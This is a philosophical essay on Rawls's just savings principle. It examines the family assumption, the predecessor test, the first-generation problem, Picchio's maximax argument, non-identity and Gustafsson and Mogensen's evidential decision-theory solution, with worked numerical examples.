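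Defenders of the family assumption can reply that people who care about their grandchildren should also care about what matters to them, including the fate of those grandchildren's own children. The leak would then harm the grandchildren too, by harming people they love. Hubin thinks this reply has much merit but that Rawls cannot use it. If the parties may take account of what their children will love in real life, they may also take account of what they themselves will love. Ordinary self-interest would then give them a reason to save for their children, and the family assumption would be unnecessary.

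That is an objection to Rawls's method, and the reply might still yield the right principle. But the reply also gives distant generations very little weight. Suppose each generation counts its children's wellbeing at half the value of its own. Great-grandchildren then count for an eighth, so their loss of 10 weighs 1.25, which is just enough to rule out burying the drums. If the drums held for nine generations and hurt the tenth, the same loss would weigh about 0.01, and the parties would bury them. Concern passed down a family line in this way effectively discounts later lives, which Rawls had rejected.

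Natural resources raise a similar difficulty. Hubin asks what would stop the parties from agreeing to save only enough for the next two generations. This may do little harm with machinery, since each generation can build more, but a society could meet the requirement for a long time and still run out of oil or topsoil.

### People without children

The family assumption also makes it hard to explain the duties of people without children. Partridge asks whether they count in the original position, and why they should pay taxes for a principle based on other people's affections. He adds that some people have no children because they worry about the future, such as those who fear overpopulation. Rawls's wording can include people without children, since they may care about a nephew or a pupil. But the assumption still leaves out anyone who cares about nobody younger, as well as children whom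 nobody loves.

In a 1973 comment that Partridge quotes, Kenneth Arrow argued that if the parties save only because of family ties, they would place the burden of saving on parents, perhaps in proportion to how many children they have. Schools and public works are forms of saving, so only parents would pay taxes for them.

Hubin has a better way to include the childless. He keeps the parties self-interested but lets them know a general psychological fact, that people in their society usually care so much about their children that they treat the children's interests as partly their own. Behind the veil, a party doesn't know whether he will have children. If he agrees to saving and has none, he loses fairly little, but if he refuses and turns out to be a devoted parent, the extra income will hardly make up for watching his children inherit a ruined environment. Saving therefore works like health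 insurance, with the childless contributing as healthy people do. This does not fully answer Arrow, because it leaves open how to divide the cost between parents and others.

Hubin argues that ruining the environment wrongs one's contemporaries, because they care about their children. He accepts that the resulting duty covers only the next generation or two. It would disappear if people stopped caring about their children. For more distant generations, he relies on a duty of beneficence, a general requirement to promote human happiness that he treats as separate from justice. This position is coherent, but it gives up most of what Rawls wanted from a savings principle, and it implies that justice does not forbid the drums.

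### Whether the assumption begs the question

Rawls had considered stipulating that the parties already have duties to their descendants, but decided against it because he wanted to derive all duties of justice from other reasonable conditions. His critics thought that stipulating love for descendants was little better. English judged the solution ad hoc, meaning that its only purpose was to produce the result Rawls wanted. Hubin asked why the parties should care about their families and not about members of other associations, and why for two generations instead of three. Arrow wondered why Rawls did not let in envy as well, and thought that a theory of justice should be able to examine the family instead of building it into the starting point.

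Barry objected that the original position was supposed to turn self-interest into principles that apply to everyone. On saving, however, Rawls assumed that people have limited sympathy for their successors and derived a duty limited in the same way. Barry wrote, "We come seeking moral guidance and simply get our prejudices underwritten" (quoted in Cormack).

Rawls can answer part of this charge. He always starts from partial motives, and the veil of ignorance makes them impartial. Among people of the same generation, it does this for family feeling too. A party who doesn't know whether he represents a land baron's family or a labourer's has no reason to let the baron keep a place like Yellowstone for his heirs forever, which Partridge worries heads of families would allow. The veil has no similar effect across generations, because the parties know that, whichever generation they belong to,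 their concern extends only to their nearest descendants. Not knowing their generation therefore never forces them to consider later people. Barry is right about distant generations, even if he overstates his case about near ones.

Brandstedt argues that the assumption also misdescribes what is wrong with refusing to save. A society whose members ignored the future would seem strangely uncaring, but it is less clear that their lack of affection alone would make them unfair to anyone. He adds that most people love their children and still cause climate change, so lack of care is unlikely to be the problem. This last point is weaker than he suggests, because parents may want a stable climate for their children and still have no way to make other people cut their emissions. A public principle is meant to solve that kind of problem.

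### Partridge's alternative

Partridge accepts that the parties are contemporaries who need a reason to save, but he wants one that everybody shares. He proposes a need for "self-transcending concern", meaning that healthy people need to care about things outside themselves that they hope will outlast them, such as a science, a place, a religious community or a system of law. When something matters to a person, he comes to see it as important in itself, so he wants it to survive him. Partridge also appeals to people's awareness that they will die, to George Herbert Mead and John Dewey's view that the self develops through social life, and to the misery of people who feel attached to nothing.

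Rawls counts self-respect among the most important primary goods, and describes it partly as a person's sense that his plans are worth carrying out. Partridge argues that people cannot have this sense if they care about nothing beyond themselves. The parties do not know which causes they will care about, but they know they will need some, and that most of these will depend on a society that lasts. They therefore have a self-interested reason to keep resources and just institutions available to later people, as far as their knowledge allows and without unfair sacrifice. Partridge calls this "just provision". It includes studying the long-term effects of policies and avoiding harmful ones, as well as saving capital.

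Brandstedt reaches a similar view from the work of Samuel Scheffler, who conjectured that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, such as cancer research, if they knew that humanity would not continue after their deaths. Brandstedt proposes adding "sustainability of values" to the primary goods. A hedonist who lives only for present pleasure might have no use for it, but Brandstedt replies that the parties do not know whether they are hedonists, and that it is rational for them to protect what most ways of life require.

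This clearly improves on the family assumption because it covers people without children, doesn't favour particular descendants, and isn't limited to two generations. The psychological claim is plausible for many people, although Partridge admits his survey of the evidence is brief and impressionistic. Some people also seem to live contentedly without causes that will outlast them.

The main weakness of Partridge's proposal is that it protects later people only as a means of preserving what earlier people value. A congregation may want its cathedral to stand for a thousand years without caring much how poor the future worshippers are. Self-respect also depends on what people expect while they are alive. Someone who dies believing that his life's work will survive has benefited from that belief, even if the work is destroyed a century later. The proposal thus gives the parties a good reason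 to avoid dangers that would worry them, but a weaker one to look for dangers they have not noticed. Partridge also says that he cannot determine how large a sacrifice would be fair, so his proposal gives the parties a motive to save but no schedule for how much to save.

### What Rawls withdrew

Rawls gave up the family assumption in stages. He says in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* that he made the changes in February and March 1975 for the German translation. The revised English text did not appear until 1999, so Hubin in 1976 and English in 1977 were criticising a version he had already altered. T. M. Scanlon notes in his foreword to a reprint of the 1971 first edition that much of the literature refers to that text.

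The revised edition keeps the argument for zero saving and still rejects an assembly, but that passage now says that an assembly would lack a clear sense and omits the remark about stretching fantasy. The edition also keeps heads of families, but only as one possible device. The other is the predecessor test, which requires the parties to want all earlier generations to have followed the principle they choose. Rawls thought that a suitable combination of the two would tie the generations together.

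Rawls dropped the family assumption in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001). According to Mogensen, the parties in these later works have no special concern for their descendants, and the savings principle has to be derived from the predecessor test without that concern.

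## The principle each generation would want its predecessors to have followed

The predecessor test leaves the parties' motives alone and adds a condition to their choice.

### The test and its origins

In *Political Liberalism*, the parties agree to a savings principle on the condition that they "must want all previous generations to have followed it". Rawls then defines the correct principle as one that the members of any generation would adopt for themselves and want other generations to follow, "no matter how far back (or forward) in time" (quoted in Pontin 2019, *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*).

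*Justice as Fairness* applies the test to a savings schedule. The parties ask what share of output they would be willing to save at each stage of wealth if every earlier generation had followed the same schedule. No generation knows its place in the order, so Rawls concludes that the answer binds all of them, including the present one. He credits the idea to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and says that Jane English reached it independently.

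The test does not depend on whether earlier generations actually saved. Pontin infers that people whose predecessors squandered environmental goods must save more to compensate. For capital, Rawls's schedule only partly supports this. The schedule ties the fraction a society must save to its wealth, so a society whose ancestors left it poor normally owes a smaller fraction than if they had left it richer. It owes more only if adequate saving by its ancestors would already have brought it to the steady state, where it would owe no net saving.

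The parties think about their predecessors only to work out what the living owe to their successors, so the test creates no duties to the dead. It therefore avoids Brian Barry's objection that relations with the dead cannot be just or unjust, because nobody can make their lives better now.

### Where full compliance does the work

Take the earlier example, in which a generation inherits 5 units if its predecessors saved and 2 if they did not, and saving for its successors costs it 1. On Rawls's 1971 assumptions, refusing to save was better by 1 in either case. The predecessor test changes the comparison in four steps:

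1. The parties choose one principle for all generations, including those already dead.
2. Under full compliance, every generation follows that principle. If the parties choose saving, they must suppose that their predecessors saved. If they choose no saving, they must suppose that their predecessors did not save either.
3. Two of the four cases drop out. The parties can no longer hope for 5 by consuming everything that thrifty predecessors left, and they need not fear being left with 1 because they saved and their predecessors did not.
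4. They compare 4, if everyone saves, with 2, if nobody does, and they choose saving.

In *Justice between generations*, English (1977) relied on full compliance in the same way. She argued that the parties should assume that other generations also save according to just principles, and that "selecting a saving principle would not be contrary to their self-interest".

However, Rawls had already assumed full compliance in 1971, and had told the parties to suppose that all other generations would save by the same criterion. Brandstedt concludes that compliance cannot be the solution. He disagrees with Daniel Attas and David Heyd, who thought the later Rawls had added it.

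He is right that compliance is not enough by itself. If the parties know only that their predecessors followed the just principle, whatever it was, they can still reason that those predecessors either saved or did not, and that nothing they choose now will change that. Step 2 also needs a link between the parties' choice and the principle their predecessors followed. Rawls provides one by requiring the parties to choose a principle they would want their predecessors to have followed. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, provide one by treating the choice as evidence of what earlier generations did. With such a link, full compliance removes the free ride that made refusing to save attractive.

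### A filter on the menu

Mogensen finds it unclear how Rawls's condition is supposed to shape the parties' choice, and considers a two-stage reading. The parties first rule out every principle they would not want earlier generations to have followed. They then choose from the remaining principles purely in their own interest.

The result depends on what "want" means in the first stage. Suppose the parties can choose among saving rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The filter might keep only the rate the parties would most like their predecessors to have followed. Mogensen worries that only a very high rate would then pass, because at this stage the parties count what they would inherit and ignore what they would have to save. They would be left with 40 percent, or 60 if that were an option.

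A weaker filter might keep every rate that the parties would prefer to no saving, which leaves 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. But in the second stage the parties treat the past as settled and consider only their own costs, so they choose 5 percent, or 1 percent if the menu includes it. The filter therefore requires either far too much saving or almost none.

It seems better to read the test as a single choice, in which the parties weigh what they would inherit under a schedule against what they would have to save under it. The wording of *Justice as Fairness* supports this, because the question there is how much the parties are prepared to save if their predecessors did the same. On either reading, Mogensen also asks why Rawls should put such a condition on saving when he puts none on principles that apply within a single generation.

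### Universality as the source of the test

In *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, Attas holds that the original position can represent mutual relations between generations even if none exist in the real world. According to Brandstedt and Mogensen, Attas thinks a condition Rawls already places on all principles of justice can justify the predecessor test.

This condition, universality, excludes any principle that would be self-contradictory or self-defeating if everyone acted on it. It also excludes any principle that is reasonable to follow only when others follow a different one. A generation that lives off its predecessors' savings and saves nothing itself seems to violate this condition.

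But the principle that nobody saves passes both parts. Every generation can follow it without contradiction, and each will live on 2 units. It also doesn't depend on other people following a different principle, since in the example refusing to save leaves a generation 1 unit better off whether or not its predecessors saved. Brandstedt and Mogensen both make this reply.

Attas could say that the principle of not saving is self-defeating in a looser sense, because almost everyone would be better off if everyone saved. But the first generation would be worse off, and Rawls's condition applies only to principles that are self-defeating for everyone. To rule out a general refusal to save, Attas would need a premise about what the parties want from their predecessors, which the predecessor test adds.

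Pontin sees the test as a return to Kant, who asked whether a person could will that everyone act on his principle. Brandstedt thinks the Kantian background may be a reason for caution. Critics of Kant have long complained that purely formal requirements cannot produce substantive duties. This is a stronger objection to Attas's derivation than to Rawls's test, which also relies on the parties' desire for primary goods.

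### The test as a model of fairness

Brandstedt argues that the unfairness the test could represent in a real society is a kind of inconsistency. Citizens who accept the institutions earlier generations built implicitly approve of the saving that paid for them. If these citizens then refuse to save, they reject for themselves a policy they wanted others to follow.

He has three doubts about this solution. The weakest seems to be his objection that the test requires the parties to have a particular desire, whereas standard decision theory usually doesn't prescribe what people desire. Parties who want as many primary goods as possible already want their predecessors to have saved, and the test only makes that desire count when they choose a principle.

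Brandstedt also finds the test more specific than Rawls's other conditions. It seems to serve only to solve the savings problem, so it may be as ad hoc as the family assumption. Gustafsson and Mogensen agree that it has an ad hoc quality, but suspect that this would not have troubled Rawls much. He wrote, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution."

A better defence of the predecessor test is that it restores the risk of suffering from one's own choice. The veil of ignorance fails to restrain the parties on saving because no generation suffers from its own refusal to save. Under the test, a party who proposes a low rate of saving must suppose that he has inherited the results of a low rate. The family assumption was not connected to the purpose of the veil in this way.

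The remaining doubt is whether a device is adequate just because living people can use it and it gives the intuitively right result, which was enough for Rawls. Brandstedt thinks the original position should also rest on an adequate picture of the people choosing, including their interest in things that will outlast them. This is a reason to prefer his proposal to add to the list of primary goods, but it isn't evidence of a mistake in the test.

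### How much saving the parties would want

Picchio thinks Rawls's test probably draws on the "golden rule of accumulation" that the economist Edmund Phelps published in 1961. Phelps looked for the constant saving rate that a generation would want every generation, including itself, to follow. A simple version of his reasoning shows why the parties would not ask for unlimited saving.

Suppose that capital wears out within a generation, so each generation works with what its predecessor saved, and that output is the cube root of capital, so doubling capital raises output by only about 26 percent. If every generation saves a fraction *s* of its output, capital *k* eventually settles where *k = s·k*<sup>1/3</sup>. Output is then *√s*, and each generation consumes *(1 − s)√s*. The table gives output and consumption, multiplied by 100.

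| Fraction that every generation saves | Output | Consumption |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 percent | 32 | 28 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 36 |
| 33 percent | 58 | 38 |
| 50 percent | 71 | 35 |
| 80 percent | 89 | 18 |

The parties must save at the same rate they want their predecessors to have followed, so they look at consumption, which is highest when everyone saves a third. If the rate applied only to their predecessors, they would look at the output column instead and want the highest rate possible.

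This answers the fear that the parties would want enormous saving, but it doesn't yield Rawls's principle. The golden rule stops accumulation where consumption is highest, and just institutions may need much less capital than that. It also leaves out the earlier generations, who had to save a third of a much smaller income before capital reached its final level.

Rawls's parties choose a schedule of saving rates for different levels of wealth. A party could propose that poor societies save 40 percent and rich ones 2 percent. If he turns out to live in a rich society, he will have inherited a great deal and will owe very little. Rawls expected the opposite pattern, with lower rates for the poor. The risk of living in a poor society restrains the party, since he must be prepared to save the stated fraction at every level of wealth. How strongly it restrains him depends on how he weighs that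 risk, and the test does not specify how he should.

Mogensen mentions a 2003 *Philosophical Studies* paper arguing that the later Rawls cannot support the modest savings schedule he wanted. This is almost certainly Steven Wall's *Just Savings and the Difference Principle*, which appeared there that year. According to Picchio, Wall argues that the parties would choose something close to continual growth, on prioritarian grounds.

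Prioritarian reasoning tends in that direction because it gives the steady state no special importance. Suppose a generation that lives on 5 units gives up 1, and every later generation gains 0.5. Even if each unit lost counts three times as much as each unit gained, the total gains outweigh the loss from the seventh later generation on.

Rawls can reply that his parties do not add up the gains of different generations. But a party who might belong to any of those generations would make a similar calculation for himself, because he would lose by the policy in only one of them and gain in many.

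A speaker at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference in Australia, proposed an "Imperative to Expedite Justice", which requires a savings principle to give some priority to reaching the material conditions for just institutions sooner. This would presumably raise saving rates for early generations, but it need not require any growth after the society has reached those conditions.

### The first generation

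The comparison of 4 with 2 assumes that the parties have predecessors. The first generation inherits 2 whatever principle the parties choose, and saving would leave it with 1. The predecessor test gives it no reason to save, because a generation without predecessors passes the test even if it saves nothing.

The parties do not know whether they are the first generation. Picchio points out that Rawls's reasoning would be straightforward if they could be sure of having predecessors. But assuming this without argument would be as ad hoc as assuming that they love their children, which at least gave even the first generation a reason to save.

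By the first generation, Picchio means the first people in the circumstances of justice who start a fair system of cooperation and give up some of their consumption for the future, rather than the first human beings. Brandstedt observes that later generations can be in much the same position. If a generation's predecessors saved nothing or left it in debt, it may be the worst off of all, and a theory that gives priority to the worst off then implies that it should not save. Full compliance guarantees that the predecessors did their part, so it excludes these later cases and leaves only the original first generation.

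Attas considers the problem contrived. Gustafsson and Mogensen quote his remark that the concept of a first generation involves a theological idea of creation and seems "more suited to mythology than to philosophy". They take him to mean that there is a vague boundary between our distant ancestors, to whom justice did not apply, and our more recent ones, to whom it did.

They reply that a vague boundary does not rule out a first generation. Some philosophers think that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. Others think that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. On both theories there was a first generation, since every way of drawing the line puts some generation first. Even if there had been no first generation, there could have been one, and a theory of justice should apply to that case. Rawls relied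 on a first generation when he explained why the difference principle should not govern saving.

Attas's other argument, which Picchio reports, is stronger. The first generation loses because it moves from an unjust situation without saving to a just one with saving. Such losses belong to what Rawls calls nonideal theory, which deals with the transition to justice, and should not affect the principles for a society that is already just.

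Picchio answers that just institutions are not firmly in place until the steady state, so this would make the whole accumulation phase a transition, in which the difference principle would not apply. Attas could perhaps accept that, since Rawls had already allowed that the strict priority of liberty might not hold in the early stages of development.

But Attas's argument would also undermine the predecessor test, which relies on ideal theory's assumption of full compliance. If accumulation belongs to nonideal theory, the parties can no longer suppose that their predecessors did their share. They could again hope to live off other people's saving, and the 1971 reasoning that led to no saving would return. A defender of the predecessor test should therefore admit that the parties might be the first generation, and explain why they would accept that risk.

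### Picchio's case for taking the gamble

Picchio tries to give that explanation. In his numerical example, the first generation gets 2 if it doesn't save and 1 if it does, so the maximin rule selects not saving. Gustafsson and Mogensen observe that Rawls therefore declined to apply maximin to saving, but that he suggested no other rule in its place.

In Picchio's view, the choice has only one of the three features that make maximin reasonable for Rawls. The parties do not know how many generations came before them or will come after, so they cannot estimate the probabilities, nor can they follow Harsanyi and give themselves an equal chance of belonging to each generation. The other two features are missing. The parties could gain much more than the 2 that maximin guarantees, and the worst outcome is tolerable because the savings principle requires little of poor generations.

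He proposes instead that the parties use maximax, the rule that picks the option whose best possible outcome is best. He does not recommend it for decisions in general. He thinks it is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

1. The parties have no way to estimate the probabilities.
2. They could gain a significant amount above the level that they can guarantee.
3. They do not risk an outcome that they could hardly accept.

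Maximax favours saving over no saving, because people in the steady state get 5 instead of 2. But Picchio points out that Rawls gave the parties few alternatives, and he adds others. His "positive savings principle" requires as much of the early generations as Rawls's principle does, but never allows net saving to stop. An "aggressive" principle keeps every generation at the level of the first, except for a very rich last generation.

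| Principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones | Last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving until the steady state | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive saving | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Aggressive saving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | highest of all |

Under positive saving, the third generation loses 1 because it must keep saving when Rawls would let it stop. But the best outcome under positive saving is better than 5, so maximax selects it over Rawls's principle. The parties therefore choose continual economic growth, which Rawls did not want his theory to require. Picchio accepts this result and says he aims to defend Rawls's method, not the conclusion Rawls drew from it.

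The aggressive principle is a problem for Picchio because its best outcome is even better. He replies that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last. Rawls treats society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next, and people cannot normally know that nobody will come after them. Picchio admits exceptions, such as an approaching asteroid, but regards them as outside Rawls's theory.

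A small change to the aggressive principle avoids this reply. Under the changed principle, every generation lives on 1 until society has built up an enormous stock of capital, which might take twenty generations, and all later generations live well from it. No party has to imagine being last. The worst outcome is still the 1 that Picchio calls acceptable, and the twenty-first generation would be far richer than under gradual growth.

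He could answer that gradual growth will overtake any fixed level if it continues for long enough. But then positive saving has no best outcome for maximax to compare, unless it is the outcome for the last generation, which he has told the parties not to consider. He also objects to aggressive saving because it allows one generation to benefit without contributing. The same objection might exclude the modified principle, but on grounds of fairness rather than maximax.

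The parties can justify some saving without a rule as extreme as maximax. In Picchio's figures, the first generation loses 1 by saving and every other generation gains at least 1. A party who wants the best average prospects should therefore prefer saving unless he thinks it more likely than not that he belongs to the first generation. He doesn't need to know how many generations there will be. Rawls might object to even this rough use of probability, but the parties would have to assume much less than they do in Harsanyi's approach. They would also be considering every generation's prospects, rather than only the luckiest generation's, as under maximax.

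The same reasoning gives no clear answer on continual growth, because the result would depend on how much later generations gain, how much each generation must give up, and how likely the parties are to live late enough to benefit. Picchio concedes that extra capital adds less and less to output, so saving might become burdensome for very late generations. He therefore allows a highly advanced society to save so little that the next generation is only slightly richer. In the golden rule example, which has no new technology, saving can never raise lasting consumption above 38. Growth there would shrink towards zero, and following his principle would in practice be hard to tell apart from a steady state.

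He also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, who connects growth with the success of liberal institutions over the last two centuries, and stagnation with declining trust and openness. Picchio calls this controversial. If Friedman were right, Rawls would have his own reason to require growth, because just institutions would depend on it, and the parties would not have to gamble on being rich.

Picchio's argument about the parties' motives is stronger. Rawls believed that beyond some point wealth hinders a good life. But the parties do not know what kind of life they want, and Rawls assumes that they prefer more income to less. That preference gives them no reason to stop saving at 5 if they can expect to gain from further growth. To keep his stopping point, Rawls has to decide in advance that the purpose of a savings principle is to secure just institutions, and let the parties choose only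 how to share the cost.

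## When the choice of principle decides who will exist

Under the predecessor test, the parties choose the savings principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. How much a society saves affects who is born and how many people there are. So far, though, the parties have compared what they would inherit under each principle as though they would exist whichever one their ancestors followed.

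### The non-identity problem

If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Saving policies influence where people work, whom they marry and when they start families. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) points out that different policies followed over several centuries would produce entirely different populations.

Suppose a risky energy policy leads to an accident in 2326 that injures many people. Their lives are still worth living, and they would never have existed under the safe policy, so the risky policy seems worse for none of them. Yet the policy still seems bad, which conflicts with the intuition that "what is bad must be bad for someone", in Parfit's words as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Philosophers call this conflict the non-identity problem.

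Parfit discusses one way out, which is to compare the lives of whoever would exist under each policy. The risky policy is then worse because it leads to worse lives than the safe one would have, even though different people would be living them. Rawls's theory seems able to make this comparison, because his parties compare positions in society without knowing which people they are. A wasteful principle could then be unjust even if everyone it impoverished owed their existence to it.

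The problem returns with the predecessor test because the parties must consider what they want from their own ancestors. Mogensen supposes that their options include the principle of saving exactly as much as people in fact saved. Under almost any other history the parties would not have existed, so if they are glad to be alive, they might want their ancestors to have followed that principle. Whatever people actually saved would then pass the test, which is absurd.

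Rawls might answer that the parties want only primary goods and that existence is not one of them, but nobody can have primary goods without existing. He could also tell the parties to suppose that they would have existed whatever their ancestors had saved. Mogensen objects that this supposition is false, and that Rawls says the parties should not reason from false premises.

### A first generation that leaves no descendants

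Gustafsson and Mogensen think the effect of saving on population creates a worse problem. In their first case, the first generation can save and bring into existence a second generation that will live much better than it does. Or it can save nothing and leave no descendants. The parties know that the first generation faces this choice, or once faced it, but nobody has told them which generation they belong to. They can work it out as follows:

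1. Nobody can make a choice that causes him never to have existed.
2. The parties' choice of principle determines whether the first generation has descendants.
3. The existence of every later generation therefore depends on their choice, while their own existence does not.
4. So the parties must belong to the first generation.

Each party wants the highest standard of living for himself, so the parties choose to consume everything and leave no descendants. The predecessor test does not rule this out, because they have no predecessors. Parties who only might be the first generation could accept the sacrifice of saving as a gamble, but these parties face no such uncertainty.

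Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that the parties should be allowed to choose to leave no descendants, even though this option reveals which generation they belong to. In their view, the veil should hide only facts that distinguish a person from others. If the parties choose to leave no descendants, the first generation are the only people who ever live, so belonging to it distinguishes nobody.

This reply is not fully convincing. If the parties chose to save, there would be later people, and knowing that they came first would set the parties apart from them. That knowledge is harmless only if we already assume the parties make the selfish choice. Still, removing one option would not solve the general problem, because many ordinary policies on saving and families affect who is born, and the parties could reason about those in the same way. Rawls also requires that principles not name particular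 people, but this does not exclude the rule "every generation is to save nothing and leave no descendants," which names nobody.

### Merely possible people and trustees

Several philosophers have proposed that some parties might represent people who will never exist. If so, a party could not conclude from his presence behind the veil that his existence is secure, and the argument would fail at its third step.

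Gustafsson and Mogensen raise two objections to the proposal. First, it gives a say to people who will never live under the principles, whereas a contract is supposed to be among the people it governs. Second, it seems to require each party to compare living with never existing. In the earlier examples a party could prefer 5 units to 2, but it is far from clear what number, if any, to assign to never having been born.

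Another proposal treats the parties as trustees, as the later Rawls sometimes does. A trustee's own existence is not at stake if he chooses a principle under which his client never lives. But if every trustee must have a real client, and his choice does not affect who that client is, he can infer that his client belongs to the first generation. If his client may be a merely possible person, he has to compare existing with never existing on that person's behalf.

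Mogensen adds that a contract between "guardian angels" represents citizens less well as free people who agree to terms for themselves. This objection seems less serious, since free people often let lawyers and delegates negotiate for them, but the logical difficulty alone shows that trustees do not solve the problem.

### Newcomb's problem

Gustafsson and Mogensen's own solution comes from a dispute in decision theory, which Mogensen explains with Newcomb's problem. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that he would take both.

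Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act he can expect to cause the best outcome. He should therefore take both boxes, because his choice cannot change what is in the opaque one, and taking both leaves him 1,000 dollars richer whatever that box holds. Under evidential decision theory, he should choose the option he would most like to learn he will choose. He should therefore take only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that he is about to become a millionaire.

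Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. The causal theorist uses the probability that the million is there without taking his choice into account, while the evidential theorist uses the probability that it is there given his choice. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the evidential value of taking one box is 990,000 dollars, and that of taking both is 11,000.

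The theories therefore disagree about when a person may use dominance reasoning. Mogensen gives an example where it fails on both theories. A man who enjoys smoking argues that he either will or won't get lung cancer, and that he would rather smoke in either case. His argument fails because smoking affects whether he gets cancer. Causal theorists reject dominance reasoning only where the choice affects which case is actual, while evidential theorists also reject it where the choice is merely evidence about which case is actual.

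### Choosing a principle for its news

Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties follow evidential decision theory. They add what they call the Evidential View, on which the parties regard their agreement as evidence about which principles govern their society, not as the cause of those principles governing it.

Under full compliance, every generation follows the just principle, so parties who choose to save learn that saving is just and that their predecessors therefore saved. Because their choice is evidence of what earlier generations did, the dominance argument for saving nothing fails, just as evidential decision theorists think the dominance argument for taking both boxes fails in Newcomb's problem.

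The parties do not even need to be certain. In the earlier example, a generation inherits 5 if its predecessors saved and 2 if they did not, and saving costs it 1. Let *r* be the probability that its predecessors followed the principle the parties choose. Then

- choosing to save is worth *4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 3r*;
- choosing not to save is worth *2r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 3r*.

Saving is better whenever *r* is above two thirds. But a causal theorist thinks his predecessors are equally likely to have been thrifty whichever principle he chooses, so for him saving is always worse by 1.

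The proposal also removes the non-identity problem. The parties already know that they exist, and nothing they learn about their ancestors could change their confidence in this. They no longer have a reason to favour the history that produced them, and can compare principles by the standard of living each would lead them to expect.

In the first case, the parties believe that nothing depends causally on their choice, so they can no longer argue from the premise that later generations do. The argument also fails if evidence replaces causation. A party may belong to the second generation even if his choice is evidence about whether that generation exists and no evidence about whether he exists. Inferring that he doesn't belong to it would be like arguing that a masked man cannot be a witness's brother because the witness knows who his brother is and doesn't know who the masked man is.

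If the parties choose to leave no descendants, they learn that they belong to the first generation. If they choose to save, they learn that they may belong to the second generation, which lives much better, and they may well prefer to learn this.

This answer works only if the parties both follow evidential decision theory and believe that their choice has no causal effects. If they believed that it had causal effects, they could still work out that they came first. If they believed that it had none but followed causal decision theory, they would not care which principle they chose.

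Gustafsson and Mogensen also point out that the proposal makes an assembly of all generations coherent again. Its members would learn something about how many people ever live, but their decision would not prevent any of them from existing.

### Whether Rawls already needed this assumption

If the proposal served only to produce saving, it would look as ad hoc as the family assumption. But Mogensen argues that Rawls's contract already relied on evidential reasoning, even within one generation.

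The parties have to agree unanimously. Rawlsians usually ignore the possibility that they won't, because the parties are in identical situations and each can expect the others to choose as he does. Mogensen tests this reasoning with two parties and two principles, P and Q. Suppose each party gets 6 if both choose P, 5 if both choose Q, and 0 if they disagree.

An evidential reasoner knows that the other party will make the same choice he does, so P is worth 6 to him, Q is worth 5, and the value of disagreement doesn't affect his decision. A causal reasoner must estimate how likely the other party is to choose P. If his estimate is 30 percent, P is worth 1.8 and Q is worth 3.5, so he chooses Q. If disagreement were worth 10 instead of 0, P would be worth 8.8 and Q would be worth 6.5, so he would choose P, hoping the other party chooses Q.

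The value of disagreement cancels out if the party thinks P and Q are equally likely, but he would need a reason to think so. Mogensen claims only that Rawlsians have too easily assumed that a causal reasoner can ignore disagreement, not that one never could. Rawls could avoid the issue by letting one randomly chosen party decide for everybody, but this would bring his theory closer to Harsanyi's, which has a single chooser, and Rawls wanted his to represent an agreement between separate people.

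Mogensen also argues that the parties' choice must have pure news value. Rawls's principles govern inequalities in people's starting places. An adult can enter the original position at any time, but by then the class he was born into is as fixed as the contents of the opaque box. For his choice to cause his starting place, he would have to make it before he was born. The psychologist Steven Pinker read Rawls this way, with the parties as ghosts waiting for bodies, but Rawls did not want his theory to depend on such a picture of the self.

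This second argument is more persuasive. A party who reasoned causally could say, "Either I was born poor or I was not, and nothing I choose now will change that." He would then have much less reason to care about equal opportunity for children. The veil's protection of the poor already faced the difficulty Rawls found with saving, so he needed some answer to it there too.

### A second generation that may never exist

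The parties have a reason to save, but they still need a way to decide how much. Gustafsson and Mogensen assume that they maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. This is difficult when the number of generations depends on luck.

In Gustafsson and Mogensen's second case, the first generation gets 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is a one-half probability that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13. A party who considers saving knows that he will exist, but not in which generation. They find three ways for him to value saving.

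| What the party treats as equally likely | Calculation | Value of saving | Principle |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Belonging to either generation that might exist | ((1 + 1)/2 + 13)/2 | 7 | Conditional ex ante average utilitarianism |
| Occupying any of the three possible positions | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 | 5 | Veiled average utilitarianism |
| Good or bad luck, and then either generation that exists | ((1 + 13)/2 + 1)/2 | 4 | Ex post average utilitarianism |

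The first method averages how well each generation can expect to do if it exists. The first generation gets 1 whatever happens, and the second gets 13 if it exists, so saving is worth 7. A life with any chance of existing counts as much as one that is certain, so saving would still be worth 7 if the second generation had only a one in a thousand chance of existing. Gustafsson and Mogensen call this an extreme form of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

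The second method counts three positions a party might occupy: the first generation with good luck, the second generation with good luck, and the first generation with bad luck. This amounts to dividing the expected total wellbeing, 7.5, by the expected number of generations, 1.5, so saving is worth 5, the same as not saving.

The third method keeps the probability of good luck at one half. With good luck the party is equally likely to get 1 or 13, so he expects 7, and with bad luck he gets 1. Saving is therefore worth 4, which is the expected average wellbeing of the people who exist, so he should not save.

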